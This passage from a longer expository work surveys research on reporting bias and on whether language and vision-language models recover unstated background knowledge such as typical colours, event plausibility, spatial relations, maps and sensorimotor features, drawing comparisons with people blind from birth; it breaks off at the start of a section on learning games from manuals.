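In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated these experiments on language models. They had BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, complete sentences such as "The person is ___", and had GPT-2 continue similar ones. Then they compared the models' scores for various verbs with how often Americans do or experience those things in a lifetime.

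Some of the models' estimates for common actions, such as eating and blinking, were more accurate than the word counts. But the models exaggerated rare events, and their estimates were less accurate overall. Words for being murdered outscored words for breathing by about 8.5 to 1 in the word counts. The ratio was higher in RoBERTa (9.7 to 1) but lower in GPT-2 (4.6 to 1) and BERT (2.5 to 1).

This is a harsh test of knowledge because people rarely write "The person is breathing" unless someone doubted it. A model that prefers "killed" may therefore be predicting the text correctly, regardless of what it knows about breathing.

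Shwartz and Choi also had models predict what happens next. Given a prompt in which a man turned on a faucet, an early GPT model wrote that "the water started running in a steady stream". In one attempt, the largest GPT-2 wrote that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". The largest GPT-2 scored 61% on a standard test of everyday causes and effects, where always choosing the more common answer position scores 55%.

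They then tried the clue from the unbroken glass by giving the models extra sentences of the form "this happened, but surprisingly that did not" and checking which versions the models rated plausible. This lowered the scores of four of the five models. In one problem, a cook runs out of onions and, surprisingly, the cook's eyes do not water. A model rated this plausible, apparently because it had linked onions with watering eyes and gave little weight to "runs out" or "not". The text may well contain the clues, but these models were too weak to use them.

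### The colour of a banana

Colour is easier to test because people can supply the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. The researchers then sorted the objects into three groups: 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with two to four, such as apples, and 115 that could be almost any colour, such as shirts.

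Writers mention an object's colour less when it is obvious. In Google's collection of books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects that could be any colour. When writers give the colour of a familiar thing, it is often because the colour is unusual. For example, "green banana" is more than four times as common in the books as "yellow banana".

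A program that always picks the colour most often printed before an object's name gets 43.9% of the one-colour objects right, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The language models did no better, even though Paik and colleagues tried several phrasings for each object and kept the best result. RoBERTa scored 42.9%, GPT-2 XL 40.4% and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, 34.3%. The models' rankings of the colours were also closer to the word counts than to people's answers.

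Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training. They found that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, did better when they used a probe to read the colours from its internal activity. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shapes, materials and sizes. They too found that models trained on images did better, and that larger models did no better than smaller ones. As an example of how text can mislead, they found that the colour Wikipedia most often gives for penguins is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

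All of these models were small, most with a few hundred million parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the colour test to much larger ones. They presented the words "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the 11 colours. In one version, five solved examples came before the question. These are the results of that version for the objects with one typical colour:

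| | Parameters | Correct colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 43.9% | 44 | 100 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7% | 22 | 42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 35 | 50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 47 | 56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3% | 60 | 53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% | 51 | 61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% | 59 | 59 |
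| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% | 63 | 57 |

PaLM was a Google model, and the GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates. Agreement is a rank correlation times 100, so it is 100 if two sources rank the colours the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

If the models had only been memorising which words appear side by side, larger ones should have agreed more closely with the word counts. GPT-3's agreement with the counts rose at first, then levelled off and fell slightly, while its agreement with people kept rising. PaLM's agreement with the counts fell with each increase in size. The comparison with GPT-2 XL's 40.4% probably understates the improvement, because Liu and colleagues used one phrasing for every object instead of picking the best of several. Some of the remaining errors were debatable. Liu and colleagues discuss ten PaLM errors and call only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake.

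Without the five examples, the largest GPT-3 still got 71.2% right, but the largest PaLM got only 53.0%, and PaLM's agreement with the word counts rose with model size. The examples probably make it clear that the right answer is the typical colour and not the word a writer would be most likely to use, since five examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 other objects. PaLM apparently had much of this knowledge already but did not show it without the examples.

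Liu and colleagues caution that their word counts cover only two- and three-word phrases in which the colour comes just before the object. Longer passages may describe the typical colour, and large models may simply remember more of these passages. The models may also have learned that writers seldom use "most" with an unusual colour.

Either way the models would have learned the colour from text, but perhaps from text that states it. The counts miss a sentence as plain as "Bananas are yellow". The study therefore shows that large text-only models can overcome a bias in neighbouring words, which Paik and colleagues had thought an inherent limit. It does not show that they worked out a fact that no writer had stated. (Whether they also represent how colours relate to one another is a separate question.)

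### Impossible events and unlikely ones

There are too many combinations of people, actions and things for a model to look up every event as it might look up the colour of a banana. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models can distinguish plausible events from implausible ones. They took sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and swapped the nouns to get "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model that had learned only which words go together could not tell them apart. A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

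The swapped version was impossible in some pairs, as with the laptop, and only unlikely in others, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". Guessing would score 50%.

| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 93% | 75% |
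| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% |

Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but a gap remained even at 30 billion parameters. Ambiguous questions explain some of the gap, since people were also less sure about these pairs. But four of the five models assigned a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide. In another set of 38 pairs, such as a cop arresting a criminal, people made no mistakes and the models scored between 79% and 89%.

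Reporting bias is one possible explanation. A nanny tutoring a boy is hardly worth writing about, while a boy tutoring his nanny might make a good story, so text makes the two look more equally common than they are. A laptop can't buy a teacher, and this almost never happens in stories either, so text gives a fair picture of what is impossible. Kauf and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation. The subject of "bought" is almost always a person or an organisation, and a model can learn that as a rule about the verb. No such rule covers nannies and boys. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

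The near-perfect scores on impossible events may also depend on how Kauf and colleagues made the sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) changed one word instead of swapping two. They compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible, with the same sentence ending in "explorer", which is merely odd. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, all from 2024. Brakes are more closely associated with cars than explorers are, so the models seem to have made the same mistake as a model that has learned only that kettles go with "hot".

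These tests measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which common words raise and long sentences lower, whether or not the event could happen. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, people's ratings hardly changed, but the models' scores often did. A probe could still detect from the models' internal activity whether an event was plausible, though less reliably for unlikely events than for impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also reports that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of plausibility. So the models may contain more knowledge about events than their sentence probabilities suggest.

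### What captions leave out

The strongest recent evidence that reporting bias does lasting damage comes from models that learn from pictures as well as text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train these models. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues predicted that captions would rarely mention where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after.

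They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, for words connected with each of the four, and checked samples by hand to remove false matches such as "jeans under $25". They estimate that spatial relations and negation each appear in 0.1% of the captions (still about two million each), before and after in 0.2%, and counting in 1.7%. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The spatial search used only four phrases ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), so the share of captions that mention position is probably somewhat higher.

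Two million captions were not enough to teach OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION, to handle spatial relations or negation. In the spatial test, a model picks one of four captions for a photograph of two household objects, and the captions differ only in the relation they describe. People got every question right. The OpenCLIP models scored between 26% and 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On negation they scored well below chance because they ignored the word "not". Shown a red object, they tended to prefer a caption that said it was not red.

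Across all four skills, the ten open models were on average 54 points behind people, but six of them were versions of OpenCLIP. The best, a version of Molmo, was about 27 points behind. Molmo's developers had asked the people who described its training images to include numbers and positions.

Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. More computing power did not improve the spatial or temporal scores and barely improved the negation scores. Counting scores improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

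Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help with spatial relations either. Japanese helps distinguish hot water from cold because it has a separate word for each, but speakers of every language seem to leave spatial details, such as the position of a cat, out of their captions.

### Why scale helped with colours but not with captions

Liu and colleagues found that larger models largely overcame reporting bias, while Kamath and colleagues found that scale hardly helped. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different things in very different models.

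A model can learn the typical colour of a banana from a few passages because it is a single fact, whereas telling left from right in a picture is a skill that has to work for any pair of objects. Kamath and colleagues point out that colours are also easier to combine with different objects. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model that has learned "black" from one can apply it to the other. One example of "before" helps much less with the next, because a scene just before a football game looks nothing like a scene just before an exam.

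Captions also leave out far more than other writing does. The reader of a caption can see the picture, so the writer doesn't need to say where the cat is, while a novelist has to say that it is on the windowsill. Most captions also end before the cat's position could matter, whereas longer texts have later sentences that depend on what earlier ones left out, as "The cup felt hot" depends on whether Mary's kettle had boiled.

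OpenCLIP's training adds to the problem because the model learns to match each caption with the right picture from a batch, rather than to predict words. If only one picture in the batch contains both a cat and a dog, the model can match "a cat left of a dog" without knowing which side the cat is on. Even the rare captions that state the position therefore do little to teach it what "left" means. This limit is compatible with the corrected omission argument, and training on a billion examples of the same kind doesn't remove it.

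The OpenCLIP models were also small, and the largest had little more than a billion parameters. At about that size, GPT-3 was still worse than word counts at naming colours. But its score was already rising with size, while OpenCLIP's spatial score was not. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their trends might not hold at much larger scales.

Among models that write about pictures instead of matching them to text, one did improve with size. LLaVA-1.5 went from 38% to 62% on the spatial test when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but its scores on the other skills changed little. Training data probably mattered more than size. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, scored 98.5%. Their makers have not published the data, so outsiders can't tell what produced these scores. Negation was still hard for all of the models,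 and the best score, by OpenAI's o1, was 65%.

### Asking people to state the obvious

If captions omit these things only because nobody needs them, people should be able to supply them on request. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having paid workers describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One group got the instructions from COCO, an older collection of captions. Those instructions didn't ask for any of the four kinds of information. Another group got instructions that asked for all four.

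| Captions that included | COCO instructions | Asked for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 44% |

People can therefore easily put this part of the background into words, unlike the background that Dreyfus thought no set of sentences could capture. But they have to be asked for it specifically. When instructions asked only for numbers and positions, workers often mentioned both, but few captions described what came before or after. Asking for longer captions wasn't enough either. When workers using the COCO instructions had to write at least 50 words about each of 50 photographs, they mentioned numbers and positions about twice as often, but no caption included negation or time.

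Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough new captions to train a model, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions about pictures. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, still about 46 points below people's, while the same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%.

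## Knowledge of the senses and of space in models trained on text

PaLM's uneven results on typical colours showed that a model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Researchers have therefore also looked for information about colour, space and time in the internal activity of text-trained models. Others have compared models' judgments about the senses with those of people, including people blind from birth.

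### What a probe can and cannot show

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, typically about 4,000 of them in a model with 7 billion parameters. A probe tries to work out some fact from these numbers. To test for knowledge of geography, researchers might give the model the names of thousands of cities and record the list $h$ that each name produces. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring $w \cdot h + b$ as close as possible to each city's latitude. Finally, they try the formula on cities they had left out. A common score is

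$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a city's real latitude, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The test on new cities is essential. A probe with 4,000 weights can fit the latitudes of 100 cities perfectly even if the numbers are random, because it has more weights than cities. It would then fail on any city it hadn't seen.

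A probe can succeed on new cities even if the model hasn't learned geography. Spelling provides some clues, since a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably a long way from one ending in "-ville". Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on a network with random parameters, which receives the spelling but has learned nothing. Simple word counts may also contain the information, in which case it did come from text but a language model wasn't needed to extract it. A model may also contain information that it never uses. The best check is to alter the model's internal numbers so that the probe reads a different answer, then see whether the model's predictions change to match.

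A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

### Colours and directions

Orange looks more like red than like blue. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether BERT and similar models had learned such similarities from text. They compared the models' representations of colour words with a system of colour coordinates in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two matched significantly better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. But when they used a linear probe, plain word counts did nearly as well as the language models. People apparently use the names of similar colours in similar contexts, so a learner can roughly recover which colours look alike from little more than neighbouring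 words. However, according to *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), the match becomes much weaker for abstract or subjective descriptions, such as a shade named after a mood.

A pattern of similarities also doesn't connect any word to a particular colour, because the pattern might fit the world in more than one way, like the seating plans that made equal sense with "left" and "right" swapped. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much help a model needs to make the connection. They drew a world as a small grid of zeros with a single 1. A 1 in the top right corner, for instance, was "northeast". They gave GPT-3 about twenty labelled grids and asked it to label a new one.

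GPT-3 might have read about such grids on the web. So in some trials Patel and Pavlick rotated all the labels together, by 90 degrees or more. A model that knows how the directions relate to each other should cope with this, just as a lost hiker who mistakes east for north will also mistake west for south. In other trials they assigned the labels at random, which destroys the relations. These are the shares of correct first answers:

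| GPT-3 on compass directions | Normal labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that the examples included | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Directions that the examples left out | 30% | 29% | 8% |

Guessing among the eight directions would score 13%. The bottom row is more informative because the model had to label a direction such as south after seeing only directions such as north and east. GPT-3's results for colours followed the same pattern, with 23% correct normally, 21% after rotation and 11% with random labels, although the scoring was generous and accepted "blue" for "navy blue". GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did little better than guessing on either task.

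So GPT-3 had learned from text how directions relate to each other, and a few examples were enough for it to map the set of direction words onto a grid, though imperfectly. But the grids were also text, so the experiment doesn't show that mapping the words onto real streets would be as easy.

Models can also know how directions relate and still reason poorly with them. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models for the coordinates of objects after swapping or rotating the compass axes. Across the paper's various tasks, models did much worse under unfamiliar rules than under the usual ones, though often better than chance. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) found that models recalled facts about directions well, but none could reliably work out, for example, that a lake is to the west of someone walking south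 along its east shore. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports that even GPT-4o lost track of its position on longer routes through a grid.

Those models are much weaker than today's, but higher scores won't necessarily show whether a model understands space. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score 100% on a benchmark of cardinal directions. They concluded that small models do such tasks largely by recognising sentence patterns, with no inherent understanding of direction.

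A model's score on a spatial task can vary with the language of the task, even though the geometry stays the same. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 1.9% of a rotation task in English and 26.9% in Korean. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. On a related checking task, a model with 1.7 billion parameters passed every item in Arabic and Thai and none in English, which looks more like a fixed habit of answering than knowledge of space.

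### A board, a map and a calendar

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The lists did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or the existence of a board, which anyone writing down a game takes for granted.

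After training, only about one in 10,000 of the model's predicted moves was illegal. A similar model did almost as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had removed from its training data, so memorising games can't explain the result. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, which shows that the model was using the information.

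Simple linear probes had done badly at this task. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because researchers had trained the probes to distinguish black discs from white ones, whereas the model represented which discs belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe trained to identify those discs worked well.

The Othello study is a clear case of a model recovering background knowledge that its text left out. But few texts are as helpful as these game records, which record every move without error and, because the games are random, include bad moves as well as good ones.

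In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary writing. In the largest version of Llama 2, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of about 0.91. Probes could also estimate when historical figures died, when books and films came out, and when a newspaper printed a headline. When the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training, its predictions for that country became much worse, though still better than chance. Part of the probe's success therefore probably came from recognising which country a place was in.

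Much of this information is in print, such as the coordinates and dates in encyclopedias. Even crude statistics about text can reveal roughly where places are. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of large American cities from how newspapers used their names.

A stricter test uses a map that no text describes. If a station is 3 km east of a museum and a hotel is 4 km north of the museum, a reader can work out that the hotel is 5 km from the station. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a region 100 km across with 1,024 places. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on sentences that each gave the distance and direction between two places. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A probe could then locate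 places that had not been used to fit it with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before this training, although no sentence had given any coordinates.

However, the training text contained far more information than the map required. The map has only 2,048 coordinates, but its 1,024 places form more than 500,000 pairs, so the sentences implied each coordinate hundreds of times over. The result shows that a model can assemble a map that text only implies, but it doesn't show that travel writing contains enough information to do so.

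Xia and colleagues next trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes. It found the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of places if it had already seen routes linking each of them to other places. It never found the exact route for places that had appeared in no route. It still used its earlier map, since its routes started about 5 km and ended about 10 km from the right points, compared with almost 50 km for a model without that map. It often couldn't recover when the researchers pushed it off its route.

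### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in models trained on taxi routes through New York. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they argued that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is too easy a test, and proposed two stricter ones. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner on the way to the same destination, the model should accept the same turns from there. If they bring it to different corners, the model should accept some series of turns from one corner but not from the other.

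The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but they often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it included roads that don't exist, some passing over others at impossible angles. These errors mattered when the model had to reroute. Forcing a detour at just 1% of turns cut one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Yet a probe could usually read the taxi's current position from the models' activity, so a successful probe doesn't guarantee that a model has a coherent map.

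Models trained on random wandering did better than those trained on efficient routes, and an Othello model trained on random games was more coherent than one trained on championship games. Good drivers and strong players avoid many possible moves, so a model that learns only from them has little evidence about what would happen after those moves.

The training penalty helps to explain how incoherent maps persist. An imaginary street adds almost nothing to the penalty if taxis hardly ever pass it, just as linking kettles with heat adds little when the stove nearly always lights. Alaswad and colleagues argue that nothing in next-word prediction forces a model's internal picture of the world to be consistent. This is true of inconsistencies that never affect a prediction, but training discourages those that do.

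In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported the same kind of shallowness in physics. They trained a model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits very accurately. Then they trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces between bodies and examined its predictions for the rest. The formula that best described those predictions made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. A model that had discovered Newton's law should have used it in every case.

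The task may not have required Newton's law, though. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so a model can predict positions well without representing forces. The model also learned from numbers, without any of physicists' written explanations. The experiment is therefore evidence about what training on prediction encourages a model to learn, but it provides little evidence about what a model can learn from text.

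### Simulated rooms and real pictures

Ordinary writing contains less information about what happens after each action than a taxi route or a game record does. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models in five programs that simulate an environment in text. The model reads a record of events so far and the next action, such as opening a drawer, and must write the program's reply. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reply exactly.

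| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 57% | 79.1% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% |

Without examples, Claude scored 65% in the household program and 57% in the science program, and a few examples raised those scores a good deal. So it already had some knowledge of how rooms and experiments work. The smaller model needed tens of thousands of recorded sessions in most environments, but its errors then stayed small over many steps. When other AI systems planned a series of actions in its simulated household, those actions succeeded in the real program about 96% as often as actions chosen there directly. For shopping, the figure was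 67%.

The two best results came from the household and science programs, where the model received a full description of the starting state, including details an ordinary text would omit, such as the contents of a closed drawer. It therefore had to learn how actions change a room, but it did not have to infer missing details from earlier events, as it did in the other environments. Exact matching also makes some scores too low, because the text adventures can describe the same situation in several ways.

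Learning from text can also prepare a model to interpret pictures. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to a program that turns pictures into numbers, and then trained the combinations on images. Skill at reasoning about pictures came mainly from text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, and kept improving with more of such text. Skill at recognising what a picture shows came from a broad range of text, and depended more than reasoning did on the image program and the later visual training. Text describing how things look was important, but a small amount provided most of the benefit.

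Like GPT-3 with the labelled grids, these models learned relations from text that became useful once connected to another kind of input. But without pictures, nobody could have measured this skill, and a text-only model couldn't have used it.

### How much a flower involves the nose

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on scales, such as how pleasant a flower is or how much people experience it by smell. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2023 to rate about 4,400 words in the same way. They had to change "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" because the models kept answering that they had no body.

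OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Agreement with people was strongest on features such as pleasantness, weaker on the senses and weakest on movement. These are rank correlations with people's average ratings, with a maximum of 1. The last three rows come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023):

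| Feature of the word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining it | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot or leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so Xu and colleagues also compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. Models showed no sign of falling short of people in 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses or movement. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six were GPT-4's.

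GPT-4, which had learned from images, improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to sight. This suggests that images helped, but the evidence is fairly weak because OpenAI changed other things between the two models. Gemini had also learned from images, yet it fell short of people on every sense. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take to support their conclusion that models struggle with the senses. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text model, so its result also shows that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

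Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or understanding movement words may depend more on having a body. The first would be a clear case of background knowledge missing from text, since a novelist who writes that someone climbed the stairs has no reason to add that the person's knees bent.

But poor ratings don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which can take in pictures. Its ratings of how much people experience things through sight still had almost no correlation with people's own ratings (−0.08). After they trained it further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, its correlation with people's ratings of words outside that set rose above 0.8 for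 seven of the eleven senses and kinds of movement.

This training can't have taught the model about each new word separately. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, and training only on ratings for the senses somewhat improved the ratings for movement. The simplest explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant information but hadn't used it to produce ratings. But the ratings came from people with bodily experience, so the training may also have added information from outside the original text. The effect was also narrow, since training on similar material in question-and-answer form improved the ratings much less.

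### What comes to mind

A rating task specifies which feature the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared this with a freer task in which people or models list whatever an abstract word brings to mind. For "justice", someone might list a courtroom, the anger of being cheated, or "fairness". The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. They then compared the models' mix of answers with people's for each of 293 nouns.

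Models listed far more word associations than people did, and far fewer feelings. The best correlation among 21 models was about 0.38. Two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97 by the researchers' estimate. But when the models rated words directly on 14 features, such as colour, taste and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, only about 0.1 below the human figure of 0.87. These are some of the results:

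| | Learned from images? | Listed properties | All ratings | Ratings of the senses | Ratings of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.97 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
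| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Fifteen of the 21 models, including all the commercial ones, can take in images, so their good ratings aren't evidence of what models can learn from text alone, and their unusual lists can't be due to a lack of pictures. The other six, two versions each of Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, take only text. Two of these six produced the lists closest to people's. Qwen3 8B reached 0.81 on the senses, far better than the older text-only models that Xu and colleagues tested.

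The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, its counterpart with vision. The text-only version did better on both tasks at both sizes tested. This doesn't support the idea that adding images would close the gap, though it doesn't show that images make the models worse either, since the versions may also differ in training data and later training. Even the models with vision often did badly on movement, perhaps because a still picture shows little of it.

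The lists measure habit more than knowledge. A model that answers "justice" with "fairness" may still know that injustice makes people angry. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in two Gemma 3 models that correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. On some dimensions, these features matched people's ratings better than the models' own ratings did. (Gemma 3 can also take in images.) Later training also contributes to the habit. Before instruction training, Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 on the lists, but it needed extra examples to do the task, and these may have influenced its answers.

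The gap also exists for concrete words, so the paper's description of it as specific to abstract words is too strong. In a second experiment, which included concrete words, the models' correlations for those words were between 0.36 and 0.53, higher than for abstract words but far below the 0.92 for people.

### Learning about appearance without sight

Studying people blind from birth shows how much anyone can learn about appearance without seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 such people and two groups of sighted people to order common animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour, among other tasks. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

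Blind and sighted participants agreed least about animals' colour, even though colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others told them, such as that elephants are grey, they would have done best on colour. The pattern of their answers suggested that they had inferred much of what they knew about other features from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers without ever being told. The omission argument overlooks this kind of learning.

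Colour is a cleaner test because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about it. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018) asked people blind from birth to judge how similar pairs of colours were. Their judgments produced an arrangement much like the ordinary colour wheel, though individuals varied more than sighted people did. Abdou and colleagues found a similar arrangement in BERT, which suggests that blind people and language models both learn this pattern from language.

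In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups explained objects' colours in similar ways and made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, because a car's colour doesn't affect how it works.

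The largest GPT-3, a text-only model, could name most objects' typical colours, but the test didn't cover why bananas share a colour and cars don't. The blind participants, by contrast, seem to have understood colour better than they knew the colours of particular objects.

These studies show that people can learn a good deal about what a sense reveals without having that sense, but not that text alone would be enough. Blind people have touch and hearing, and they learn their first words from people who share their surroundings. They can hold a toy elephant and compare its shape with that of a cat. They can ask a question and get an answer meant for someone who can't see, whereas most writers assume that their readers can. But a language model has far more text to learn from. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

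## Tests in which a model must learn from a book

Most people can learn a new card game from a page of rules because they already know about cards, taking turns and winning. Researchers can measure how much of this prior knowledge a machine needs by giving it a text written for people on a subject new to it, then testing what it can do.

These experiments bear directly on the bootstrapping problem. A system that does much better with the text than without it has learned something from reading. If another system gets little from the same text, the differences between the two suggest what a reader needs to know first. Learning Reader, for instance, needed a large store of knowledge from CYC as well as stories in simplified English. Later systems have worked from unsimplified books.

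### Learning games from their manuals

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that used the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game about building an empire. The program had hardly any knowledge of English. Before each move, it played many simulated games from the current position. For each move it considered, it picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant and labelled its words as describing an action, a situation or neither. A neural network combined the sentence with the state of the game to estimate how good the move was, and the program adjusted the network to fit the scores of the simulated games.

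Nobody told the program what any sentence meant. The manual recommends building cities on plains or grassland, and from the scores alone the program came to associate grassland with the words "city" and "build". In full-length games it beat the game's built-in opponent 65.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the best version without the manual. (The win rates first published in 2011 were too high, because the game crashed more often when the program was losing.)

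A more detailed comparison counted only games won within 100 turns:

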